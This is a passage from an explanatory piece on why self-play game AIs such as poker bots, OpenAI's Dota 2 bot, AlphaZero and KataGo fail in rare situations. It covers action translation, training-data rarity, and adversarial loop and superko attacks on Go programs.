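Schnizlein and colleagues proposed choosing between the modelled sizes at random, with probabilities that depend on how similar each one is to the actual bet. They found that this made the program much less exploitable. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, argued that earlier mappings lacked a theoretical justification and introduced the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. If $x$ lies between two modelled sizes $A$ and $B$, the program treats it as $A$ with probability

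$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise, with all bets measured as fractions of the pot.

The formula follows from the simplified bet above. The program calls with probability $1/(1+A)$ when it treats the bet as $A$ and $1/(1+B)$ when it treats it as $B$. For bluffs of size $x$ to break even, the average has to equal the correct calling rate for $x$:

$$\frac{f(x)}{1+A}+\frac{1-f(x)}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

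Solving for $f(x)$ gives the mapping. With $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $x=0.75$,

$$f(0.75)=\frac{0.25\times1.5}{0.5\times1.75}\approx0.43 .$$

The program treats the bet as half the pot 43% of the time and as the full pot 57% of the time. It therefore calls with probability $0.43\times0.67+0.57\times0.5\approx0.57$, which matches the correct rate of $1/1.75$. The 43% is below one half, even though the bet is midway between the two sizes, because the correct calling rate falls faster at small bets than at large ones.

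The mapping makes this bluff unprofitable, but in full poker more cards and bets follow. If the program calls the three-quarter-pot bet, the pot grows to 2.5 times its earlier size. The program's model has the pot at either 2 or 3 times that size, because it treated the bet as one of the two sizes in its model. Random rounding cannot correct this error, so the program bases its later decisions on the wrong pot size.

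### Solving for the actual bet

Nested subgame solving removes the need to round. Brown and Sandholm's program begins with a strategy for the whole abstract game, which they call a blueprint. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program builds a model of the game after that exact bet, solves it during play, and adds the solution to its strategy. It repeats the process for each later unmodelled bet in the hand.

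The program cannot solve the rest of the game in isolation, because it doesn't know the opponent's cards. Its best strategy now depends partly on what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can either sell the coin, which is worth $0.50 if it landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails, or make the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses $1 if the guess is correct and gains $1 if it is wrong.

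The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. The first player then expects 0.50 from the guessing game after heads and −0.50 after tails, the same as from selling. If the two sale prices swap, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time instead, even though the guessing game itself hasn't changed.

Subgame solving handles this by letting the imaginary opponent take a fixed payoff instead of entering the new subgame. For an unmodelled bet, Brown and Sandholm set this payoff to an estimate of what the opponent could have won using only the bets in the blueprint. The solver then searches for replies that leave the opponent no better off for making the unusual bet.

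The method works well only if those estimates are good, and it gives up the strict guarantee that the new strategy will be no more exploitable than the old one. Brown and Sandholm found that estimates can be good even when the strategy behind them is poor. In a smaller form of poker, perfect play earns the second player about 37 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. Solving an abstraction 0.02% as large as the full game gave an estimate of 35, although an opponent could beat the resulting first-player strategy by 112.

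Brown and Sandholm report that nested solving greatly outperformed the best earlier form of rounding. They used these techniques in Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Solving the remaining game takes the most computation near the start of a hand, when most of the hand is still to be played. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) made nested solving practical there too by having the program search only a limited distance ahead, so it can play without rounding bets.

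Each new subgame may still include only a few of the opponent's possible later bets. These omissions are acceptable because the program can solve another subgame if the opponent makes a bet that was left out. The Dota 2 bot could not similarly work out the effect of an early wand during a match, so its programmers had to add the item and train the bot further.

### Taking actions away

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), a single-author preprint from May, tests how removing legal actions affects agents that learn by self-play. It uses five learning algorithms, ranging from simple tables of action values to neural networks: Q-learning, PPO, NFSP, a neural-network version of NFSP, and DQN. The agents play Kuhn poker, which has three cards; several sizes of Leduc poker, a slightly larger game; and two games in which players move around a small grid.

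Before each of the victim's decisions, an attacking program could remove one legal action. It was trained to pick the removals that reduced the victim's reward most. The other player kept all its actions. The table gives the average reward per hand for DQN agents in Leduc poker. An information state is everything a player knows at a decision, such as their own card and the bets so far.

| Victim's information states | No removal | Random removal | Targeted removal |
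|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Kujur describes targeted removal in the largest game as 4.8 times as damaging as random removal, based on the ratio of the two final rewards. If damage is measured as the loss from the reward without any removal, the ratio is about 5.4. In a separate test in the smallest Leduc game, both methods removed actions in the same number of information states. The victim's reward was −1.03 with random removal and −2.32 with targeted removal, so the attacker did not succeed merely by removing actions in more places.

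Another experiment varied when the victim lost its actions. A Q-learning agent in the smallest Leduc game averaged a reward of 0.05 with all its actions. When it trained normally and lost actions only during the test, it averaged −0.58. When it continued to train without them, its reward fell to −2.65, and an agent that trained without them from the start averaged −2.71. The extra training did not help, probably because the opponent was also learning and could adapt to the victim's reduced choices. But when Kujur froze the opponent in Kuhn poker, the victim's losses were only slightly smaller, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty.

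Kujur's attacker changes the rules for the victim, so even a perfect player might do worse without the missing actions, and no amount of experience could restore them. By contrast, the bot that lost to Pajkatt needed experience of its opponent's early wand. That action was legal throughout, and a perfect player would have had a good reply to it.

An agent whose encoding omits a legal action is more like the agent that trained without certain actions from the start, since it too must play a full game with fewer options than its opponent. But an encoding usually omits the same action everywhere, while Kujur's attacker chose the most damaging one to remove in each situation. In one grid game, the victim averaged 0.70 with all its moves, 0.71 when it could never move up, and −0.58 when the attacker chose which move to remove. When the missing move was always the same, the victim could find another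 route, at least in a game this small.

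## Situations that self-play rarely reaches

An agent can respond badly to a situation that its training games rarely produced, even if its input includes every relevant feature and its output includes every legal move. This is partly because training minimises an average loss, in which rare situations carry little weight.

### What a rare situation adds to the loss

Let $d(s)$ be the visitation distribution, here the share of training positions that are in state $s$. Let $\ell(s)$ be the network's error in that state, for example the squared difference between its value estimate and the result. Training reduces

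$$L=\sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s).$$

Suppose that some class of states makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training positions. If the average error is $\ell_{\text{rare}}$ inside the class and $\ell_{\text{common}}$ outside it, then

$$L=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{common}}+\varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rare}} .$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the network is as wrong as possible in the rare states, predicting a certain win (1) when the result is always a loss (−1). The squared error in those states is 4, but it adds only 0.000004 to $L$. If the error on common states is 0.5, reducing it by 0.001% would lower $L$ by more than correcting every rare state would.

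The formula implies that training does very little to correct the network if it is wrong in rare states. The network may still be right in them by generalising from common states.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured how error varies with the frequency of a position in AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four. A position's frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to its rank, so the thousandth most common position occurred about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Even random play gives a similar curve, because all games branch out from one starting position.

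They then used a solver to find the true value of each position. The networks' error rose as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were easier. The solver needed far less time for them because less of the game remained, so difficulty alone would have made the error fall. In Oware and checkers, where some late positions recur unusually often, the largest networks improved on those positions and got worse at more important early ones. The networks were small and the games fairly small, but the results fit the formula well.

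### Why stronger play makes rare situations rarer

A situation that takes four 1% moves, as in the earlier example, comes up once in 100 million games on average, so ten million games of training have about a 90% chance of never including it. Plaat notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, relied on a very large number of games to cover more of the state space. But each additional 1% move makes a situation a hundred times rarer, so training would need a hundred times as many games to reach it as often.

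If the four moves are bad, the situation becomes even rarer as the agent improves, because a stronger agent gives those moves less probability. When each falls from 1% to 0.5%, the situation becomes sixteen times rarer and occurs once in 1.6 billion games, so the agent gets less practice at answering the moves. Meanwhile, its estimates for the positions that follow keep changing, because training adjusts the same weights to fit other positions.

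AlphaZero's method of choosing moves further reduces the variety of its chess games. According to *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), the program picks moves at random, in proportion to how often its search visited them, only for the first 30 moves of a game. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The paper's own version ran 400 simulations per move in training, so in the opening it had at least about a 1 in 400 chance of playing any move its search had visited, and no chance of playing one the search had ignored. Later in the game, the program makes a particular mistake only if that is the move its search visited most.

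A designer can add random moves to self-play, but on a large board they rarely produce a particular sequence of bad moves. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained agents that moved at random 30% of the time in Connect Four and 15% of the time in 9×9 Go. With seven columns to choose from, random play picks a particular bad move with probability $0.3/7\approx4.3\%$, so four specified moves come up about once in 300,000 games. 9×9 Go starts with 82 options, including the pass, so the probability falls to $0.15/82\approx0.18\%$, and four such moves come up about once in 90 billion games. More random moves would help, but Boige and colleagues warn that broad, uninformed sampling may use most of the training on irrelevant states.

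If reaching a position takes four particular moves and two of them are the agent's, an outside opponent can choose its own two but has to wait for the agent to play the others. If the agent plays each with 1% probability, this happens on average once in 10,000 games. The most dangerous gaps are therefore the positions that an opponent can reach while the agent plays its normal moves.

### Chess positions outside self-play

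Zahavy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small diagram of a hypothetical game. Play starts in state 0, and one line of best play leads through states 1, 4 and 6. An agent that has settled on this line trains on those states. Only a suboptimal move leads to state 3, so if the agent is placed there, it has had no practice at finding the best move.

States 5 and 7 can be just as unfamiliar to the agent, even though best play can reach them. In state 1 the opponent has two equally good moves. If a copy of the agent always chooses the same one during self-play, an opponent who chooses the other takes the agent out of its self-play distribution without making a bad move.

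Zahavy and colleagues collected two sets of puzzles to test AlphaZero on positions of this kind. The *Challenge set* has 15 puzzles that require a series of correct moves. The *Penrose set* has 53 positions in which the agent has to judge the result, and is named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who proposed two of them. Many are blocked positions or fortresses, where the side with more pieces cannot break through.

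In one such position, White can draw by moving the king back and forth. The network on its own predicted a win for White, but search corrected this to a draw. In Penrose's original position, White draws by moving the king to a white square and loses with any other move. The network gave all legal moves about the same prior and predicted a win. After searching, the program predicted a loss.

The table gives the share of puzzles each agent solved. The reduced training used smaller batches of positions.

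| Training | Simulations per position | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 1 million | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Reduced, with half the games starting from puzzles | 1 million | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Full | 1 million | 28.89% | 40.88% |
| Full | 100 million | 30.0% | 45.28% |

The agent that started games from the puzzles learned the solutions through self-play, without being given them, so the positions were not too hard for this kind of network and search. But it was tested on positions it had trained on.

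Zahavy and colleagues therefore held some Penrose positions out of training. The agent solved 88.24% of the held-out positions when the set was split at random, but many of these were variations of positions it had trained on. It solved only 11.76% when they held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, so what it had learned from other puzzle families hardly carried over to this one.

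Lack of practice on the puzzles explains only part of the failure. Full training raised the Penrose score from 3.64% to 40.88% without any games that started from the puzzles, so the score in the first row is partly due to a weaker agent. The agent also failed to solve some puzzles even when games started from them, because self-play did not find the long series of moves they required. Starting some games further into the solutions and choosing moves more randomly raised the Challenge score to 94.11%.

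These positions came from people looking for ways to confuse chess engines, so the scores don't show how often AlphaZero misjudges the positions in its ordinary games. (Zahavy and colleagues' main proposal was a team of agents that learn to play differently from one another.)

### The 2017 public Dota trial

In August 2017, OpenAI let visitors to The International play against its one-on-one Dota 2 bot and try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games. OpenAI does not report how many they won, but it sorts the successful exploits into three types.

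The strangest was creep pulling. New creeps regularly appear on each side and march along a lane towards the enemy. The exploit worked as follows:

1. The player went behind the bot's outer towers, to where its creeps appeared.
2. The player attracted a new group of creeps, which gave chase instead of marching down the lane.
3. The player kept moving and collected each later group in the same way, until dozens of creeps were following.
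4. The player's own creeps now met little resistance in the lane and gradually destroyed the bot's tower.

A copy of the bot would have had to leave the fight and keep running through several groups of creeps before this gave it an advantage. Trying only the first step or two would mostly waste time, so self-play was unlikely to find the whole sequence by accident.

The second exploit used two items, an orb of venom and wind lace, which made the player much faster than the bot at the start. The player used this speed to kill the bot early and then needed only one more kill to win. As with Pajkatt's early magic wand, the bot had probably had little practice against this combination, although OpenAI does not say whether any of the approved item builds included it.

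In the third exploit, several strong players killed the bot at the first level by landing three to five "razes", a damaging spell, in a short time. OpenAI says this took a lot of skill. The bot cast razes itself, so the spell was familiar, and these players seem to have won mainly by aiming it well. The razes therefore poorly fit OpenAI's description of all three exploits as cases where the bot met situations very different from those it had seen.

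Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the bot. In another game, a player tried and failed to distract it by rushing it with the courier.

Self-play also fixed a weakness that the bot's copies exploited. During the week of the championship, a new version began losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, which baited other copies into attacking it. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait. The copies had plenty of practice against baiting because they baited one another, but they presumably did not use creep pulling on one another.

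### Value errors for actions an agent rarely takes

A lack of practice matters only if the network's estimates are wrong, and experiments on Atari video games show how wrong they can become. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) uses agents that learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$. This value is an estimate of the total reward after taking the action, with later rewards discounted. The agents usually take the action with the highest value.

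The researchers trained these agents in pairs whose networks differed only in their random starting weights. The active agent played the game, while the passive agent learned from the same experience in the same order but never chose an action during training. When the researchers tested both, the passive agent generally played much worse.

The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent normally took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

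Errors on rare actions do so much damage because the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the network correctly values the usual action at 10 but values a rare action at 11 when it is really worth 2. The agent will choose the rare action every time. An active agent would soon learn the action's real value by trying it, and would lower its estimate. The passive agent's data hardly ever include the action, so its estimate can stay at 11.

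In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy started with the same skill as the original, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

These agents normally learn from targets that include their own value estimates, so early errors might compound. This doesn't seem to fully explain the passive agent's poor play, because it still played badly when it used the active agent's estimates instead, even though its overestimation disappeared. The copied agents also collapsed when they learned directly from the rewards that followed each action. They predicted the results of typical actions well, and their large errors were on unusual ones. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

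Experience of other actions did help. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent chose more of its actions at random. The gap between them shrank substantially when 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when half did.

A self-play agent generates its own data, so if it overrates a move, it can discover the error by playing that move. It can't correct its estimates this way for a good move that it underrates and never tries, or for positions that follow moves its copies never make. In those positions, it has the same problem as the passive agent. However, the Atari agents didn't use search and faced no learning opponent, so the experiments don't show how large the errors would be in a program like AlphaZero.

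### StarCraft tasks with too little variety

If training games are similar enough, an agent may hardly need to observe the game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the agents work together against the game's built-in opponent. Each battle always starts with the same units in the same places.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity number. Without information about allies or enemies, the agents could learn only which actions to take at each time step. They did much worse overall than agents with the usual input, but just as well in several battles. In 10 of the 14 battles, at least one of the two learning methods produced a good policy without the usual input.

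Ellis and colleagues also took agents trained with the usual input and tried to predict their value estimates from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the error was only 5–10% of the average value. The battles unfolded so predictably that the time step gave nearly as good an estimate as the full observation.

An input feature can have little influence on an agent's play because nothing in training made it matter. Testers can't detect this from a high win rate if every test begins in the same way as training.

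SMACv2, the researchers' replacement benchmark, randomises the units and their starting positions. With this change, agents that saw only the time step and their identity failed to learn a good policy on any map. The new battles were also much harder for agents with the usual input, which won about half of the battles between equal teams and very few when 20 units faced 23. But SMACv2 draws its test and training battles from the same random distribution, so a good score does not show that an agent can handle a start outside that distribution.

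The original SMAC is an extreme case. Self-play in Go or chess produces far more varied games than a fixed battle against a fixed program, and an agent that ignored the board would lose nearly all of them. An agent could still learn to ignore a single feature that rarely affects the result.

### What the convergence results assume

Since idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, one might expect enough self-play to remove all these weaknesses. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent gains against an agent beyond the game's fair value. If $v^*$ is the fair value for the agent and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is its expected result when it plays strategy $\pi$ against an opponent's strategy $\sigma$, then in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

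$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma).$$

An agent's worst-case value is the minimum over every strategy the opponent could use, whereas the training loss averages over the states that self-play visits. A class of states that makes up a fraction $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ of those visits has almost no effect on the loss, but if an opponent can force the agent into one of these states, the agent may be exploitable in every game.

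The classic convergence result is for *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player games of this kind. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who replies only to the opponent's latest strategy cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors, although the average over time approaches one third for each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore calls it an error to report the final version from plain self-play, instead of the average, in such games.

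This objection applies to poker, and probably to Dota 2, where players hide information from each other and act at the same time. It is weaker in chess and Go, where the best strategy doesn't need to be random. Zahavy and colleagues compared six ways of choosing training opponents in chess, including plain self-play and a form of fictitious play, and none had a clear advantage on the puzzles. They suggest chess may have too few rock-paper-scissors cycles for the choice to matter.

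The assumption that players find best replies is harder to satisfy in any large game, because a true best reply takes account of every legal move, including those nobody has played. Some versions of the theory allow approximate best replies, but a copy of the Dota bot that never discovered creep pulling was far from the best reply if creep pulling would have won the game.

Other guarantees require the program to update every state. For games like Connect Four, Boige and colleagues describe an exact method that finds the value of every position in at most as many passes as the longest game has moves. Connect Four has about $10^{12}$ positions and lasts at most 42 moves, so a computer that updated a billion positions per second would finish in about 12 hours. At the same speed, a single pass over Hex would take more than 300,000 years even on a 7×7 board, which has about $10^{22}$ positions.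 *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that another method gets close to an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but this is little help in Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ states.

Convergence can be slow even with exact calculations. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the error of fictitious play shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/n}$ after $t$ rounds if each player has $n$ strategies, and nobody can prove a better general rate. Halving the error can therefore take $2^n$ times as many rounds, which is 1,024 times as many for 10 strategies and about $10^{30}$ times as many for 100. Newer methods need only about four times as many rounds to halve the error, but their guarantees also assume exact calculations.

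Neural networks break that assumption because, unlike a table that stores a separate value for every state, they use the same weights for all states, so fitting one state can change the output for another. Murphy says that a neural version of fictitious play converges to an equilibrium if its action values converge to the optimal ones, but the Atari experiments show that such values can be far from correct for actions missing from the data. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* says that self-play with search, the method AlphaZero uses, reaches the value of perfect play in the limit where a table covers the states. For real programs with neural networks, the support comes from experiments, not a convergence theorem.

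KataGo's defeat doesn't contradict the theory, because the large rings of stones that beat it rarely form in self-play and no real training run covers every position in Go.

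## Learned rules that fail on rare shapes in Go

KataGo plays most unfamiliar positions well, so the rarity of these rings does not by itself explain why it misjudges them. Its input also includes every stone on the board, and its output has an entry for every point where it could have played to save a ring.

The fault must therefore lie in what the network computes from its input. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, thinks the network learned a way of judging groups of stones that works for nearly every group in its training games but fails when a group forms a loop.

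### Groups, liberties and eyes

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour on neighbouring points form a *group*, and the empty points directly next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, which removes its stones from the board. A group with one liberty is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

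An *eye* is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent cannot usefully play there unless it is the group's last liberty, because the new stone would have no liberties. A group with two eyes is safe because neither eye can be its last liberty. A surrounded group without two eyes has to capture some of the stones around it before it is captured. The side with more liberties usually wins that race.

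Most groups branch like a tree, so anyone who follows a line of stones eventually reaches an end. In the attack Wang and colleagues discovered, the adversary builds a group and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. For much of this time, KataGo could still save the ring, for example by capturing stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The researchers' web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which a later version of KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98. It could still have saved the ring at move 210 but lost it at move 217.

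Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the attack also works against other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

### Early trouble with large groups

Before anyone built the attack, Go players had noticed related mistakes in Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an article about Leela Zero's network, Wu cited old reports of positions in which the program failed to recognize that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari. He took them as a sign that the network had learned many shortcuts that almost always work, rather than a general method for counting liberties.

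In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player described a similar case. Leela Zero was playing PhoenixGo, another Go program, and estimated its winning chances at up to 90%. It missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, and raising the search to 10,000 simulations did not help.

One position is weak evidence, but Wu saw the same pattern in his own experiments. Neural networks easily counted the liberties of small groups but struggled with large, sprawling ones. As far as he could tell, supplying the liberty counts as an extra input removed the blind spots about liberty shortages, so the networks evidently had trouble computing the counts rather than using them.

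### How a count goes wrong in a loop

The KataGo networks that lost to the attack were *convolutional*, meaning that each layer calculates numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves about one point per layer and takes many layers to cross the board.

Wu suggests that the layers learn to pass liberty counts along a group. Suppose a stone has one neighbour to the east and one to the west. If a count of 3 arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, the layers pass a count of 4 to the west. Counts travel east in the same way. The group's total is the stone's own liberties plus the counts that arrive from both sides.

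The method also works for a branching group. The count that leaves a stone in one direction is the stone's own liberties plus the counts from all its other neighbours. Only one route connects any two stones in such a group, so each liberty reaches each stone once. (This ignores liberties that touch two stones of the same group.)

A loop has no last stone where the count can stop. Compare a row of eight stones with a ring of eight, give every stone one liberty, and pass counts in one direction only. If $m_i(t)$ is the count leaving stone $i$ after $t$ steps, then

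$$m_i(t+1)=1+m_{i-1}(t),\qquad m_i(0)=0 .$$

In the row, nothing arrives at the first stone, so $m_0$ is always 0, but in the ring the eighth stone comes before the first.

| Steps | Count at the end of the row | Count at any stone in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 | 8 | 24 |

Both counts are correct after eight steps. The row's count then stays at 8, but the ring's count keeps rising and reaches 24 after 24 steps, three times the true number.

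A ring this small would not make KataGo miscount, because tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape. A larger ring needs more steps before the count goes wrong. Counts travel round the ring in both directions, so in a ring of 30 stones, the counts reaching a stone from its two sides together cover the whole ring after about 15 steps. Every further step adds liberties that the total already includes.

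To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which parts of the ring a count had already covered. Wu thinks this is much harder to learn. Each layer has its own weights, so the network cannot learn the procedure once and reuse it in every layer.

The example simplifies what a Go network probably computes. Strong players care less about a group's literal liberties than about how many moves the opponent would need to capture it. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. Wu expects the network's count to be closer to this number of moves.

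In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that he gave KataGo's network a simple way to gather information from the whole board within a single layer. This made the network much stronger, but it evidently still failed on loops.

### Counting eyes

Wu believes that the network miscounts eyes in the same way, and he advises researchers to study eyes first because the effect should be easier to see. In the training games, groups with two eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them, so if the network counted a ring's only eye twice, it would rate the ring as completely safe.

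A high liberty count does not guarantee that a ring-shaped group survives. If every group around the ring has two eyes, the ring cannot capture any of them, and extra liberties only delay its death. Overcounting the ring's liberties might therefore lead to a wrong evaluation in some positions but not in others.

A rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones also fails on loops. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. Wu tells Go Magic that, as a rough rule, an eye is false when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, in which two strings of stones meet at two false-looking eyes and so form a loop. Each string touches both eyes, so an opponent who plays in one still leaves the other as a liberty, and the group lives.

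A network that relied on the diagonal rule would treat a living loop as dead. KataGo lost its games by making the opposite error, treating a dying loop as alive, so overcounting explains those losses better.

### The evidence for Wu's account

Wu's best evidence is that, in many positions KataGo misjudged, editing the position to break the ring removed the error, even if the group inside was still surrounded. It did not seem to matter whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

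In the discussion thread *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a commenter objected that miscounted liberties couldn't be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his view, because the network handles such problems when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one.

This is convincing evidence that the loop causes the error, but weaker evidence that the network passes counts along the stones. Breaking the loop would also help if the network used some other rule that depends on a group having ends. Testing the counting idea directly would require examining the network's internal activations.

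Wu estimates that large loops, in groups that are not already safe for other reasons, occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that many looped groups have enough eyes or liberties to live, so the faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck.

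Failures this rare add very little to the average training loss, so training hardly corrects the rule. When KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to start from positions with loops, its evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months. This fits the idea that the network had been trained on too few examples.

In 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right, even if some details were wrong. He told Go Magic that people are still not entirely sure why neural networks make the mistake.

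### A Go program without convolutions

If convolutions caused the error, a network that does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour might avoid it. A *transformer* uses a mechanism called attention to let every point on the board use information from every other point in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of transformer first designed for images. They trained it only on games it played against itself, following a recipe similar to KataGo's.

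The transformer was estimated to have reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The project's page *Vision transformer* attributes the loss to a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer had not. Ryan Li, the professional who won that game, agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer beat him.

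The transformer was still vulnerable to loops. Without further training, the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That is a low figure, but such a weak adversary should have won almost none. After more training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, also beat the transformer with a loop, and the transformer misjudged loops even on an 11×11 board.

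*Vision transformer* describes one game in which the program completed its ring at move 248 and captured the group inside it at move 255. The adversary then built a new group in the empty space, and by move 283 the program could no longer save the ring.

The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolutions, though convolutions may still contribute to it, and Wu may still be right about how the network counts. Attention lets a network compare distant stones directly, but the network can still learn to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour if that works in nearly all its games. Before the experiment, Wu said he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

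In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024), a network that combined convolutional and transformer layers was less vulnerable to the attack than a convolutional network. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

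Each network also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average squared error on the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Answering 0 for every point would give an error of about 1, so the mixed network's predictions were still poor. The mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games, which may account for some of its advantage.

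On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training site announced the first official release to support transformer networks, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. The site bases its ratings on games between KataGo networks, so they give little information about how the transformers handle loops.

### Self-play and scarce examples

Convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only copies of itself may explore too little and settle on a flawed way of judging groups that neither side ever exposes. Wu puts more emphasis on how rare loops are in the training data and how many different fights a loop can produce.

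The two explanations overlap, because self-play determines how often loops occur in KataGo's training games. But the results of Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness, since their convolutional network learned from human games and still usually lost to the attack. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an article by the researchers behind the attack, reports that large loops are rare in human games too. This favours scarcity as the explanation, although such small networks may have lost some of the games by playing badly.

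Even a training set with many loops would leave gaps, because loops differ in ways that affect the right move. A loop may have a large eye, a small one or none, and it may contain another loop. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the loop may be in a capturing race with the stones inside it, the stones outside it or both.

These differences can leave few examples of each combination, as some invented numbers show. If seven features matter and each has three possibilities, there are $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. If one game in 1,000 contains a loop and all the combinations are equally common, each occurs about once in 2.2 million games. KataGo's current training run has produced about 106 million games since 2020, so each combination would have come up roughly 49 times without any added loop positions. Rarer combinations would have come up much less often.

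Human players need far fewer examples than networks do. Wu tells Go Magic that the two-headed dragon can confuse people at first, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A network that has trained on many loops can still lose when the group inside the loop is slightly different, even though the shapes look much the same to a person.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on KataGo that does not involve a loop. It exploits the superko rule against repeated positions. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, but the program still walks into the following trap:

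1. The adversary has a group that should be dead, next to a single KataGo stone.
2. KataGo plays a second stone beside the first for no good reason, and the adversary captures both.
3. KataGo would normally capture the adversary's new stone in return. But this would restore the position from before the gift, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye, which saves the group.

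The adversary won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which used 512 visits. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training that network.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206, KataGo offered two stones, which did no harm in that position, and it repeated the offer several times. After the adversary made an eye at move 263, another gift would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the other side of the board at move 366, and lost the game as a result.

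The superko input marks only moves that are illegal now. When KataGo chooses whether to give up the stones, the recapture is not yet illegal, so the network would have to infer from the position that it soon will be. It would also have to account for which version of superko is in force, because KataGo can play under several rule sets. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule.

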